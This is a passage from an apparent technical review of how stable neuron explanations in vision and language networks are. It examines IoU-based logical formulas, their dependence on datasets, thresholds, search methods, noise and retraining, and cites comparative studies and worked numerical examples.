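The average scores are nearly the same in every row, so two sets of explanations can fit equally well and still differ in almost half of their concepts. Some of the agreement at the top of the table is uninformative, because weak activations often don't match any concept and the search then falls back on a default such as "building". Agreement is lowest for the strongest activations, the range closest to what Mu and Andreas explained.

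The comparison also ignores every concept that follows an AND NOT. La Rosa and Gilpin reason that different exclusions can give a formula the same overlap with the neuron, so it matters little which one the search picks. This is true on the images used for the search, but "cat AND NOT car" and "cat AND NOT tree" can cover the same positions in one collection and different positions in another. Exclusions also matter for control, since the water formula can't predict the effect of recolouring the water without "AND NOT blue". Counting exclusions would probably lower the 56%.

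To find out why the explanations differed, they used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from specific to general, and merged concepts that shared a meaningful parent. They then measured how often the remaining mismatched concepts appeared together in the images that activate the neuron.

| Kind of mismatch | Share of all concepts |
|---|---|
| WordNet can merge the two concepts | 4% |
| They appear together in more than 75% of the images | 8% |
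| They appear together in more than 50% of the images | 17% |
| They rarely or never appear together | 19% |

The shares add up to 48%, slightly more than the 44% that differ in the strongest range. The 12% in the first two rows are mostly harmless, since they come from different levels of detail, as with "mountain" and "hill". In one case the human masks led to "CD player" and the model's masks to "video player", probably for the same object. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute the other 36% to gaps in the concept list, which force the search to pick from poor substitutes. Some mismatches are errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

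A missing concept is the easiest cause to fix. Neuron 1 had the label "trade name" with an IoU of 0.093, but it seemed to activate on shop windows, for which ADE20K has no label. La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts and had the model redraw the masks. The search could have left the new concepts out of the formula, but it included them and the IoU rose.

The gap is much larger when the probing images have little to do with the network's task. La Rosa and Gilpin also studied a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species. They had no suitable masks for its bird photographs, so they probed it with ADE20K's street and indoor scenes. The best-fitting concepts for the strongest activations included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. The score for "pool table" is more than five times the average single-concept score that Mu and Andreas measured, so a high IoU doesn't guarantee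 a relevant label. The neuron responds to something in pictures of pool tables, but that doesn't explain how it helps the network identify birds. People rated the concepts' relevance to the classifier's task, giving the ADE20K formulas an average of 1.51 out of 5 and formulas built from bird photographs and bird vocabulary an average of 4.30.

### When a concept is common in one dataset and rare in the other

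Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the main culprit is the difference between the two distributions. Dogs have a base rate of 12.0% in Pascal and 0.5% in ADE20K. A made-up neuron shows how much a gap like that can do by itself. Suppose the neuron fires on 80% of the positions that show a dog and on 1% of all other positions. If dogs fill a fraction f of the data, then

IoU = 0.8f / (f + 0.01 × (1 − f)).

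The numerator of the IoU is the dog area where the neuron fires, and the denominator is the whole dog area plus the false alarms elsewhere. Where dogs fill 12% of the data, the IoU is 0.096 / 0.1288, or about 0.75. Where they fill 0.5%, it is 0.004 / 0.01495, or about 0.27. The neuron behaves identically in both cases, but the second collection has far more non-dog area, relative to dog area, in which to produce false alarms. Dogs account for 92% of the neuron's firing in the first collection and 29% in the second.

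This calculation assumes the same activation threshold in both collections, but Network Dissection resets the threshold on each dataset so that the neuron fires at 0.5% of positions. Where dogs fill 12% of the data, that limits the score to 0.5/12, or 0.042, even for a neuron that fires only on dogs. Where dogs fill 0.5%, a perfect score is possible. The usual moving threshold may therefore make the neuron look better in the collection with few dogs, the opposite of the result with a fixed threshold.

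The label can change, and not just its score, only if the neuron also responds to something else. Suppose that, at a fixed threshold, the neuron fires on 40% of the positions that show a horse, 80% of those that show a dog, and 1% of the rest.

| Candidate | IoU where dogs fill 12% and horses 1% | IoU where dogs fill 0.5% and horses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.723 | 0.116 |
| horse | 0.035 | 0.315 |
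| dog OR horse | 0.721 | 0.372 |

One researcher would call this a dog neuron and another would call it a horse neuron, and both would be reporting the scores correctly. Formulas don't solve the problem, because adding "OR horse" slightly lowers the score in the first collection. The search would therefore stop at "dog", and anyone who relied on that formula would be surprised when the neuron responded to a horse.

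The firing rates of 80%, 40% and 1% are the same in both collections, so reporting a neuron's firing rates inside and outside a concept removes most of the effect of frequency. This takes no more data than IoU.

### When the neuron responds to unrelated things

If a neuron responds to both pool tables and horses, both labels are correct but incomplete. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested for such polysemantic neurons by scoring each of the 69 relabelled neurons on both of its labels. Only 7 had an IoU above 0.04 for both, so they concluded that polysemantic neurons don't explain the changes.

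That check has the weakness shown in the dog example. A neuron that is on at 0.5% of positions can't reach an IoU of 0.04 with a concept that covers less than 0.02% of them, even if it fires everywhere the concept appears. A horse detector would fail the check on a collection with almost no horses. The 7 neurons are therefore a minimum, and the true number could be much higher. For comparison, Mu and Andreas judged 31% of the neurons they inspected to be polysemantic.

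Of the three causes, polysemanticity is the most serious problem for control. Extending the list can fix a missing word, and reporting firing rates can correct for frequency. But turning down a neuron that responds to pool tables and horses affects both, even if its explanation is good.

### The same neuron in four text collections

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known demonstration that a neuron's apparent meaning depends on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, they ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The collections were questions posted on Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT's final layer produces 768 numbers that summarise a sentence, and they treated each number as a neuron. For a given neuron and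 collection, they read the ten sentences that activated the neuron most and looked for a pattern.

For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from the question-answering passages reported events and began with a date. Those from the novels described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Across the four collections, the annotated neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

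They then repeated this with random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons (20 of 25), in 82% of the sets for random directions (27 of 33) and in 14% of sets of ten sentences drawn at random (4 of 29). With samples this small, the true rate for either neurons or random directions could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, but there is no sign that neurons are more meaningful than random mixtures. In Bau and colleagues' rotation test on an image network, by contrast, mixing the neurons removed 80% of the distinct concepts. Besides using a different network, Bau and colleagues scored masks across a whole dataset, while the BERT annotators looked for a common pattern in ten sentences.

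Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the way BERT represents sentences as points in space, with similar sentences close together. The four collections form separate clouds, and a simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. The ten sentences furthest along any direction lie at the edge of a cloud, often near each other, so they tend to have something in common. In another cloud, the sentences furthest along the same direction share a different theme. Unusual sentences make the illusion worse. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion remained after the researchers removed the most unusual 10% of the Quora sentences. The annotators' imagination also contributed, since one found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

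The experiment also provides some evidence of stable meaning. For each neuron and each of 915 common words, the researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.6% of the pairs showed a steady trend in the same direction in all four collections. That is far more than chance would produce, so a few neurons do track something general, but most of the trends in one collection don't hold in the others.

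Later work on language models has mostly built on this result without repeating the experiment. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, still uses the 2021 experiment to illustrate the problem, and recommends testing a description on text other than the examples behind it. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that some neurons in the language models GPT-2 and Pythia may avoid this problem. They study "next-token neurons", whose output weights closely match one word, such as "go". Researchers can identify these neurons from the weights alone, so that part of the label can't depend on a probing dataset, but it describes only what the neuron promotes, not what activates it. To find what activates these neurons, Neo and colleagues use a varied corpus, and each set of top prompts came from at least two of its parts. They acknowledge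 that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest activations only in one kind of text.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, a study from September 2026, examines small sets of neurons that other researchers had identified as signs that a language model is making something up. Unlike the BERT experiment, it considers separately whether detection works on new data and whether the same neurons are selected. Detection with such neurons also worked on other models and datasets. But the choice of neurons was only moderately stable when the researchers resampled the data, and 19 of the 22 neurons selected in a model called Gemma 3 4B were strongly correlated with others that could have replaced them. A detector can therefore work on new data even when the list of neurons changes, which is encouraging for monitoring a model but not for changing it by adjusting particular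 neurons.

### Freezing an explanation and testing it elsewhere

In nearly all of these comparisons, researchers run the labelling method again on the second dataset and compare the words. Any difference could come from the neuron's behaviour, the concept list or the search. The direct test is to score a formula found on one dataset, unchanged, on another. If "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" still marks the positions where the neuron fires, the formula is stable in the sense required for control, even if a new search would return different words.

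Nobody seems to have published this test for logical formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin come close, reporting results on six further probing datasets, but they ran a new search on each one. For human masks and the strongest activations, the mean IoU was 0.098 on an extended version of ADE20K, 0.077 on Pascal VOC and 0.053 on Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street scenes. These averages show that the search finds formulas of roughly similar quality each time, but not whether any neuron kept its formula.

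Researchers have tested whether a single label, once fixed, still fits a neuron on new pictures. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, a 2023 paper, derived labels from ADE20K images and tested them on new pictures found by searching for the label. Neuron 1, labelled "cross walk", responded far more strongly to 47 held-back pictures of crosswalks than to other pictures. Some labels fail this test. In a 2024 follow-up, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, a neuron labelled "living room" was active for 78.0% of living-room pictures and 67.5% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

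Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, went a step further and compared the same frozen labels across two collections. Their network classifies ADE20K scenes. They measured how often a neuron fires on Google images that do not show the labelled object, and then repeated the measurement on 1,050 ADE20K images after paying people to fill in missing annotations. These are the results when "firing" means exceeding 20% of the neuron's highest recorded activation:

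| Label | False firing, Google images | False firing, ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| buffet | 12.4% | 25.8% |
| cross walk | 6.8% | 16.4% |
| central reservation | 58.0% | 34.3% |
| building (two neurons together) | 12.3% | 5.2% |
| building and dome | 45.1% | 5.9% |

The rate of false firing depends on what the pictures without buffets show, which differs between a Google search and a set of annotated scenes. It doesn't depend on how common buffets are, so frequency can't explain why the rate doubled. For four of these five labels, a neuron's reliability changed by a factor of two or more, even with the label and threshold fixed and a measure that accounts for frequency.

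Dalal and colleagues conclude, more favourably, that the error rates measured on Google images hold or improve on ADE20K. Their tests found significantly lower false firing on ADE20K for between 13 and 23 of 33 labels, depending on the threshold. They then ran a second test on only the labels that had passed the first, which made it almost certain to succeed. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against this kind of circular analysis. The two image collections are also less independent than they look, because the network had trained on ADE20K.

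They also misread the 12.4% rate for "buffet" as meaning that, when the neuron fires, the detection is wrong at most 12.4% of the time. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pictures show a buffet and the neuron fires on all 100. It also fires on 12.4% of the other 9,900, or about 1,225 pictures, so more than nine in ten of its detections would be wrong. Judging how much to trust a firing neuron requires both firing rates and the frequency of the concept in the data the model will receive.

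Researchers studying language models have run a closer equivalent of the frozen test on features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at a time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) describes selecting features that separate answerable from unanswerable questions on one dataset and applying them to others. Performance varied widely between datasets. Combining more features improved results on the original dataset, but on the others it did no better than the best single feature and sometimes did worse. This is worrying for formulas, because the formula search also raises its score by adding concepts, and nobody has checked whether the extra concepts help on other datasets.

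Other results on sparse autoencoders conflict. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports tests on eight datasets with shifted inputs, including questions in a different language and cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Single features often did worse than an ordinary classifier trained on the raw activations. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that in image models, the features outperformed the raw activations on unfamiliar images. Transfer evidently depends on the model and the task, so these results can't replace a test on formulas.

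A frozen-formula test would need three reference points. The first is the formula's score on new images from its original source, which shows how much of the original score came from luck in the search. The other two are scores on the second dataset, one for the best formula a fresh search finds there and one for a formula borrowed from an unrelated neuron. Suppose a formula scores 0.10 on the images used in the search, 0.08 on new images from the same source and 0.05 on the second dataset. If a fresh search reaches 0.09 on the second dataset and a borrowed formula gets 0.01, the original formula keeps half of the fresh search's advantage over the borrowed one. If it scored only 0.01 there, the same as the borrowed formula, it would have described the first collection rather than the neuron.

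The experimenter would also have to freeze the activation threshold, since resetting it changes which positions count as "on", and use concepts that both collections annotate. La Rosa and Gilpin's approach makes the second requirement easier to meet, because a segmentation model can apply one list of concepts to any set of images, although its errors would then affect the results. ADE20K and Pascal already have human annotations for the concepts they share. Scoring a frozen formula requires no search, only one comparison per neuron, and both collections have been public as parts of Broden since 2017.

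## The same neurons explained with different settings

Two researchers who probe the same neuron with the same images can report different formulas, because each must choose an activation threshold, a search method and a list of concepts. In this section, an explanation is stable if it survives a change in these choices. The network stays the same throughout, and only one experiment changes the images, by adding faint noise.

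### The activation threshold

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) lowered the usual threshold in steps from the top 0.5% to the top 50% for 100 randomly chosen neurons, and reran the formula search each time. As the threshold fell, colours became more common in the formulas and objects became rarer.

Mask size alone doesn't seem to explain these changes. A lower threshold enlarges the neuron's mask, which could favour concepts that cover more of the picture, but colours and objects cover similar areas on average and moved in opposite directions. Equal-sized bands at the bottom and top of the activations also gave different mixes of concepts. La Rosa and colleagues conclude that neurons respond to different concepts at different activation strengths. Their comparison counts kinds of label across all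 neurons, so it doesn't show what share of neurons change formula between, for example, the top 0.5% and the top 1%.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) describe neuron 136 in the last block of a ResNet-50, which responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and more weakly to dog-like animals. A high activation threshold produces a label about snow that leaves out the animals.

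The weaker activations matter because the network uses them. Oikarinen and Weng switched off the neurons of the ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how much the accuracy and the loss changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that activated a neuron most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. A photograph in the top 100 matters over seven times as much as an average one, but nearly all of the neuron's effect comes from the others. La Rosa and colleagues got a similar result by blanking out one range of activations at a time. Removing the top 0.5% changed 12.9% of the network's predictions, and removing a band of middling activations changed about 12%. The middling bands contain many more activations, so each activation matters less. Someone who turns off a neuron because of a label based on its peak activations also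 removes the effects of its weaker ones.

### Five ranges instead of one

Clustered Compositional Explanations, La Rosa and colleagues' method, covers all of a neuron's non-zero activations. It sorts them into five ranges with K-means, which groups numbers so that each lies close to its group's average, and gives each range its own formula. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* takes its five-way split from this method. Mu and Andreas's method is the special case with a single range that starts at the top-0.5% threshold.

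Five searches per neuron would have been too slow, since the original search took over an hour per neuron on the researchers' computer. The researchers sped it up by calculating an optimistic estimate of each formula's score and fully comparing only the formulas with a high enough estimate. This cut the time to under two minutes. The number of ranges, five, is also a setting, but the results were not very sensitive to it. With ten or fifteen ranges, the scores fell slightly and most of the formulas were repeats.

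In the weakest range, 93% of 128 neurons in the ResNet-18 received formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few formulas recurred across neurons. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, every range received formulas of this kind. They call activations with these default labels unspecialized. In the ResNet-18, the share of unspecialized activations fell to 37% in the second range, 1% in the third and zero in the top two. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this comparison with untrained networks, and the labels for strong activations pass it, at least in the sense that an untrained network doesn't produce labels of that kind.

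Activations are unspecialized when they are close to zero, not simply when they are the lowest. The DenseNet-161 layer in the study doesn't replace negative numbers with zero, so its activations can be negative and values near zero fall in the middle range. In that layer, 95% of the middle ranges were unspecialized, compared with 5% of the lowest and 5% of the highest.

Above the unspecialized level, many neurons show what La Rosa and colleagues call progressive specialization, in which weaker activations correspond to general concepts such as "building" or "sky" and stronger ones to more specific objects. Neuron 455, for example, responds to streets in more and more specific settings as its activation rises. The weaker activations also tend to lie around the object that triggers the strongest ones. If neuron 483 followed this pattern, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" would describe only its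 strongest activations, and the neuron might respond moderately to water of any colour. Painting the water blue would then reduce the neuron's activation without eliminating it.

Other neurons respond to unrelated things at different activation strengths. Neuron 368, for example, responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks. When the researchers inspected 128 neurons by hand, about 85% had unrelated labels across the five activation ranges, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas counted using only the top activations. The researchers warn that these judgments are subjective, but the gap is large.

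### Detection accuracy and activation coverage

IoU combines two different kinds of error in one number. La Rosa and colleagues separate them with two more measures, both of which use the number of positions where the neuron is on and the formula is true:

- Detection accuracy divides this number by all the positions where the formula is true. It is the share of the formula's region in which the neuron fires.
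- Activation coverage divides it by all the positions where the neuron is on. It is the share of the neuron's firing that the formula accounts for.

In the ten-position example from the first section, "water" has a detection accuracy of 3/4 and an activation coverage of 3/4. Adding "OR river" raises the coverage to 4/4 but lowers the accuracy to 4/6. The IoU rises from 0.60 to 0.67 and shows only the net effect. The three measures are linked by

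1/IoU = 1/(detection accuracy) + 1/(activation coverage) − 1.

The two measures enter this equation in the same way, so opposite kinds of formula can have the same IoU. The IoU is 0.099 both for a formula with 90% coverage and 10% accuracy and for one with 10% coverage and 90% accuracy. The difference matters for control. If the formulas' links with the neuron are causal, removing the first formula's concept from a picture will usually silence the neuron, but adding it will rarely turn the neuron on. Adding the second formula's concept will nearly always turn the neuron on, but removing it will usually do nothing because something else is keeping the neuron on.

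These are the averages for the last layer of the ResNet-18, with ADE20K as the probing dataset. The last column covers the images in which the neuron fires within the range, and gives the share where some of that firing falls inside the formula's region.

| Explanation | IoU | Detection accuracy | Activation coverage | Images accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concept, top 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
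| Formula, top 0.5% | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Formula, range 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Formula, range 2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Formula, range 3 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Formula, range 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Formula, range 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

IoU is highest in the weakest activation range, where nearly all the labels are defaults. Weak activations cover large parts of nearly every image, and so does "black OR blue OR grey", so the two overlap a lot even though they are unrelated. Ranking explanations by IoU would therefore put the least informative ones first.

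For the usual top 0.5%, replacing a single concept with a formula raised detection accuracy slightly and left coverage almost unchanged. In about 86% of the images where a neuron reaches its top 0.5%, none of that firing falls inside the formula's region. But when an image contains what the formula describes, the neuron fires on it 53% of the time. A typical formula therefore names one of the things that turn a neuron on, and most of the neuron's strongest firing has some other cause. Neurons differ widely, but these averages suggest that adding a concept to a picture is a safer way to use a formula than removing one.

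### Finding the best formula for certain

Even with a fixed threshold, the result depends on the search, because beam search can miss the best formula. In November 2025 (revised May 2026), La Rosa and Gilpin published an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest IoU without scoring every candidate.

The algorithm calculates a ceiling for each partial formula, the highest IoU that any longer formula starting that way could reach. For example, suppose a neuron is on at 100 positions. "Cat" covers 30 of them, along with 50 positions where the neuron is off. No other concept covers more than 10 of the neuron's positions. A formula that extends "cat" with two more concepts, using only OR, can then cover at most 30 + 10 + 10 = 50 of the neuron's positions. OR never removes positions, so the formula still covers the 50 where the neuron is off, and its IoU is at most 50/150, or 0.33.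 If the algorithm has already found a formula that is certain to score 0.40, it can discard all such extensions of "cat". The real algorithm also handles AND and AND NOT, examines the partial formula with the highest ceiling first, and stops when no remaining ceiling is above the best score. A ceiling is never too low, so the search can't discard the best formula.

Overlapping concepts make the ceilings less exact. At a position with only one label, such as "cat", the algorithm can calculate the effect of adding a concept by simple addition. At a position labelled "cat", "leg" and "black", it can't determine how much two concepts overlap until it builds the combined mask, so it can only give limits. With 25 concepts that never overlap, explaining a neuron took 0.08 seconds. With Broden's 1,198 concepts, many of which overlap, it took about 96 minutes, roughly as long as the original beam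 search. In that time, the algorithm estimated scores for about 128 million candidates and calculated exact scores for only 47, on average.

La Rosa and Gilpin then compared the best formulas with those from beam search, for formulas of up to three concepts on Broden.

| Network | Neurons with a different formula | Of these, same IoU | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, best formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
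| ResNet-18 | 9% | 17% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 2% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 27% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The mean scores cover only the neurons for which the two searches disagreed. Averaged over all neurons in the ResNet-18 layer, the gain from a perfect search would be about 0.0004. Most of the formulas that beam search missed use AND or AND NOT, the connectives that make a formula specific. Widening the activation range from the top 0.5% to the strongest of the five ranges didn't solve the problem, as beam search still gave a different formula for 33% of DenseNet neurons.

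The guarantee is useful because two researchers with the same data and settings will get the same score, but it doesn't extend to other images. Like beam search, the algorithm also builds formulas one concept at a time, so it can't return "(table AND dining room) OR (floor AND corridor)".

### Near-ties

The tiny gains suggest that many formulas have almost the same score. These neurons come from the first nine in each network for which the searches disagreed:

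| Neuron | Best formula | IoU | Beam-search formula | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 45 | (house AND NOT outdoor garage) OR roof | 0.1633 | (house AND NOT manufactured home) OR roof | 0.1632 |
| ResNet-18, 41 | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop | 0.0691 | (butcher's shop OR rubble) OR meat | 0.0687 |
| ResNet-18, 70 | (bed AND NOT brown) OR ball pit | 0.0611 | (bed OR ball pit) OR pillow | 0.0610 |
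| ResNet-18, 30 | (table AND dining room) OR balcony interior | 0.1001 | (balcony interior OR indoor control tower) OR dinette | 0.0875 |
| AlexNet, 21 | (waiting room OR home poolroom) AND floor | 0.0313 | (road AND street) AND NOT white | 0.0281 |

The two searches give formulas with nearly the same fit but different wording, and the formulas make different predictions about new pictures. The best formula for neuron 45 predicts that a manufactured home will activate the neuron and that a house in a picture of an outdoor garage won't. The beam-search formula predicts the opposite. An IoU difference of 0.0001 is too small to favor either formula. The formulas differ more for neuron 21, where one describes floors in waiting rooms and the other describes roads. Both of that neuron's scores are below the 0.04 that Bau and colleagues required of a detector, so probably neither formula describes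 it well.

We can't tell from two formulas per neuron how common near-ties are. La Rosa and Gilpin acknowledge that formulas with very different concepts can score almost the same, and they suggest returning every formula within a chosen distance of the best score. Their algorithm could do this, but more slowly, because it could discard fewer candidates. This list would be more useful than the best formula alone to someone planning to edit pictures. If all the formulas on the list give the same prediction for an edit, it is reasonably safe to try. Other edits would need a test first.

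### Clauses that no data tested

Two formulas can also have the same score but mean different things. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the best formula was "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The first formula implies that the neuron responds to ball pits except in dining rooms, but Broden has no image with both labels, so it can't test this. The data support the exclusion only for flowers, which do appear in dining rooms.

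The same thing happens with ordinary objects. For neuron 91 of the ResNet-18, beam search gave "(pasture OR tent) AND NOT sky" and the best formula was "(pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent", both with an IoU of 0.0611. "Pasture" labels the whole photograph, so excluding the sky removes the upper part of it. The exclusion probably doesn't affect "tent", because annotators don't mark the same pixel as both tent and sky. The data contain no evidence that the neuron fails to respond to tents seen against the sky, though the beam-search formula could suggest this.

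La Rosa and Gilpin's algorithm gives a score of zero to exclusions that have no effect, such as "cat AND NOT dog" when no position has both labels. This rule doesn't apply to "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" because the exclusion removes some flower positions. IoU can't separate the two ball-pit formulas either, since they cover the same positions. A simple check would be to count how many positions the exclusion removes from each concept in a formula, and how often the neuron fires at those positions. The count for ball pits is zero, so the exclusion gives no evidence of how the neuron would respond if someone edited a picture to put a ball pit in a dining room.

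### Noise on the probing images

When the leading candidates are nearly tied, even a tiny disturbance can change the label. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* describes how often this happens when random noise is added to the probing images. The network was VGG-16, another convolutional network trained on Places365, and the researchers tested two labelling methods. One was Network Dissection. The other was MILAN, which uses a trained captioning model to write a phrase about the images that activate a neuron most. They shifted each pixel value by a random amount with a standard deviation of between 0.01 and 0.05, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Even at 0.05, the images look unchanged. These are the shares of neurons in the last convolutional layer whose label changed when every image had noise:

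| Standard deviation | Network Dissection | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.03 | 10.4% | 35.9% |
| 0.04 | 13.5% | 38.3% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

The paper's headline figure, that noise of 0.02 changes up to 28% of labels, is for MILAN. Network Dissection was much steadier, with 6% of labels changing at the same noise level. The layers closest to the output, where researchers usually look for formulas, were the most fragile. At 0.02, no Network Dissection labels changed in the middle of the network and about 1% changed in the next block. The type of noise also mattered, since coin-flip (Bernoulli) noise of 0.02 changed 12.5% of Network Dissection labels in the last layer.

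Part of the gap between the two methods arises because Network Dissection compares masks over more than 63,000 images, while MILAN describes only a neuron's top few images, and small changes in activation can reorder those. To decide when two phrases differ, the researchers scored how similar they were in meaning and set the cut-off by judging 500 pairs by hand. Under that rule, a switch from "plants" to "green grass" counts as a change, so some of MILAN's changes are harmless.

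The study didn't test formulas, but they would probably change more often than single-concept labels under the same noise, because more of the candidates are nearly tied. It's unclear how much this would matter for control, because the study counts changed labels but doesn't report how well the old labels still fit the noisy images. If an old label's score dropped by only 0.001, it would describe the neuron about as well as before. Deliberately designed changes to the images can alter far more labels than random noise while being just as hard to see.

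### Weighted sums and the choice of concepts

A formula is either true or false at each position, but a neuron's activation is a number. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron with a weighted sum instead. For example,

predicted activation = w₁ × P(dog) + w₂ × P(pet),

where P(dog) is the probability that the image shows a dog, and the weights w₁ and w₂ measure how strongly each concept drives the neuron. The probabilities come either from human labels or from SigLIP, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP. To find the weights, a computer fits a regression to the neuron's activations on 70% of the probing images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds a short explanation one concept at a time, adding a concept only if the correlation between predicted and real activations on another 10% of the images rises by more than 0.02. An explanation can have at most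 ten concepts, and the average for the last layer of the ResNet-50 was between four and five.

Weighted sums have some advantages over logical formulas. They predict the activation itself, so they need no activation threshold and cover the whole range instead of the top 0.5%. Their description of neuron 136 can include both the snow and the dogs. They also estimate the size of each effect, such as how far the activation will fall if the dog is removed from a picture, while a formula can only predict that the neuron will switch off. Clustered Compositional Explanations returns five formulas with up to fifteen concepts between them, which are harder to read than one sum.

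But a sum can't express everything that a formula can. "Water AND NOT blue" means that blue matters only when there is water. A sum with a positive weight for water and a negative weight for blue lowers the prediction for every blue thing, including a blue car. Near-ties also affect sums. When two concepts usually appear together, a small change in the data can shift the weight from one to the other.

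Oikarinen and Weng compared three concept lists for the last layer of the ResNet-50. They measured how well the explanations predicted each neuron's activation on the remaining 20% of the images, using a second model to estimate which concepts each image showed.

| Concept list | Number of concepts | Mean correlation with real activations |
|---|---|---|
| Class names, Broden labels and common nouns | 8,438 | 0.377 |
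| Common English words | 20,000 | 0.356 |
| ImageNet class names | 1,000 | 0.338 |

The longest list didn't do best, perhaps because it lacks precise terms, such as the names of ImageNet classes. A search over a longer list can't do worse on the probing images if that list includes the shorter one, but it can still do worse on new images. The choice of list changed the correlation by about a tenth. Replacing SigLIP with CLIP changed it more, lowering it to 0.324.

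These figures are averages of fit, and an explanation's wording can change more than its fit. For one neuron, the version that used human labels gave "2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument", while the one that used SigLIP and the longer list gave "4.02 × seafood + 3.81 × crustacean + 3.47 × wind instrument". The two explanations clearly describe the same neuron, but the weight for "wind instrument" is nearly three times as large in the second. Oikarinen and Weng attribute such differences to how the two versions measure the presence of a concept. A weight is therefore meaningful only with the detector used to fit it, and has to be recalibrated for any other.

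On the ResNet-18 trained on Places365, weighted sums had a mean correlation of 0.44 with the real activations when SigLIP supplied the concepts and 0.34 with human labels, compared with 0.20 for Network Dissection. The test favours the sums because Network Dissection predicts only the peaks. The model that judged the images was also a SigLIP model, but a different one. With a CLIP model as the judge, the correlation for the SigLIP-based sums fell to 0.32, still higher than for the other methods. Even a correlation of 0.44 means the explanation accounts for only about 19% of the variation in a neuron's activation.

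A test by Oikarinen and Weng is closer to what control requires. They replaced a neuron's real activation with the one its explanation predicts and measured how much this changed the network's output. A score of 1 means that the output is unchanged, and 0 means that the explanation does no better than always using the neuron's average activation. In the last block of the ResNet-50, weighted sums scored 0.073 with SigLIP concepts and 0.043 with human labels, and Network Dissection scored 0.017. They did not test logical formulas, although a formula could make the same kind of prediction with only two numbers, one for when it is true and one for when it is false.

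## Whether neuron concepts persist across training runs

Changing the sample, the dataset or the settings doesn't change the network's weights, but training does. If a developer retrains the network from new random weights, a control method built on one neuron is useless until someone locates that neuron's concept in the new network. Fine-tuning, or training a finished network further on new data, can also change what a neuron responds to. Here, a concept is stable if researchers can find it again after either kind of training.

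### Matching neurons between runs

The simplest check is to count how many neurons detect a concept in each run, and how many distinct concepts they detect. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports training AlexNet on scene photographs three more times, each time from new random weights. Both counts were about the same in every run. But similar counts don't show that the runs detect the same concepts, such as water.

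Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, matched individual neurons. They took five copies of the language model GPT-2 that differ only in their random starting weights, and compared them like this:

1. Run the same 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through every copy and record each neuron's activations.
2. For each neuron in one copy, find the neuron in another copy whose activations correlate with it most strongly. Do this for all four other copies and average the four correlations.
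3. Repeat the search with random mixtures of neurons in place of the other copies' neurons, and subtract the result.

The subtraction corrects for luck, because among nearly 100,000 candidate partners, at least one will always resemble a given neuron a little. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if the remaining correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal, as were 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in the small GPT-2.

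The universal neurons usually have a clear meaning. Many respond to a particular word, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet have a neuron that responds to them. Others respond to medical text or to places in Canada. The best neurons to label are therefore the most likely to reappear after retraining, but there are very few of them. Many universal neurons also have near-duplicates in the same network, so switching one off may leave others with much the same function.

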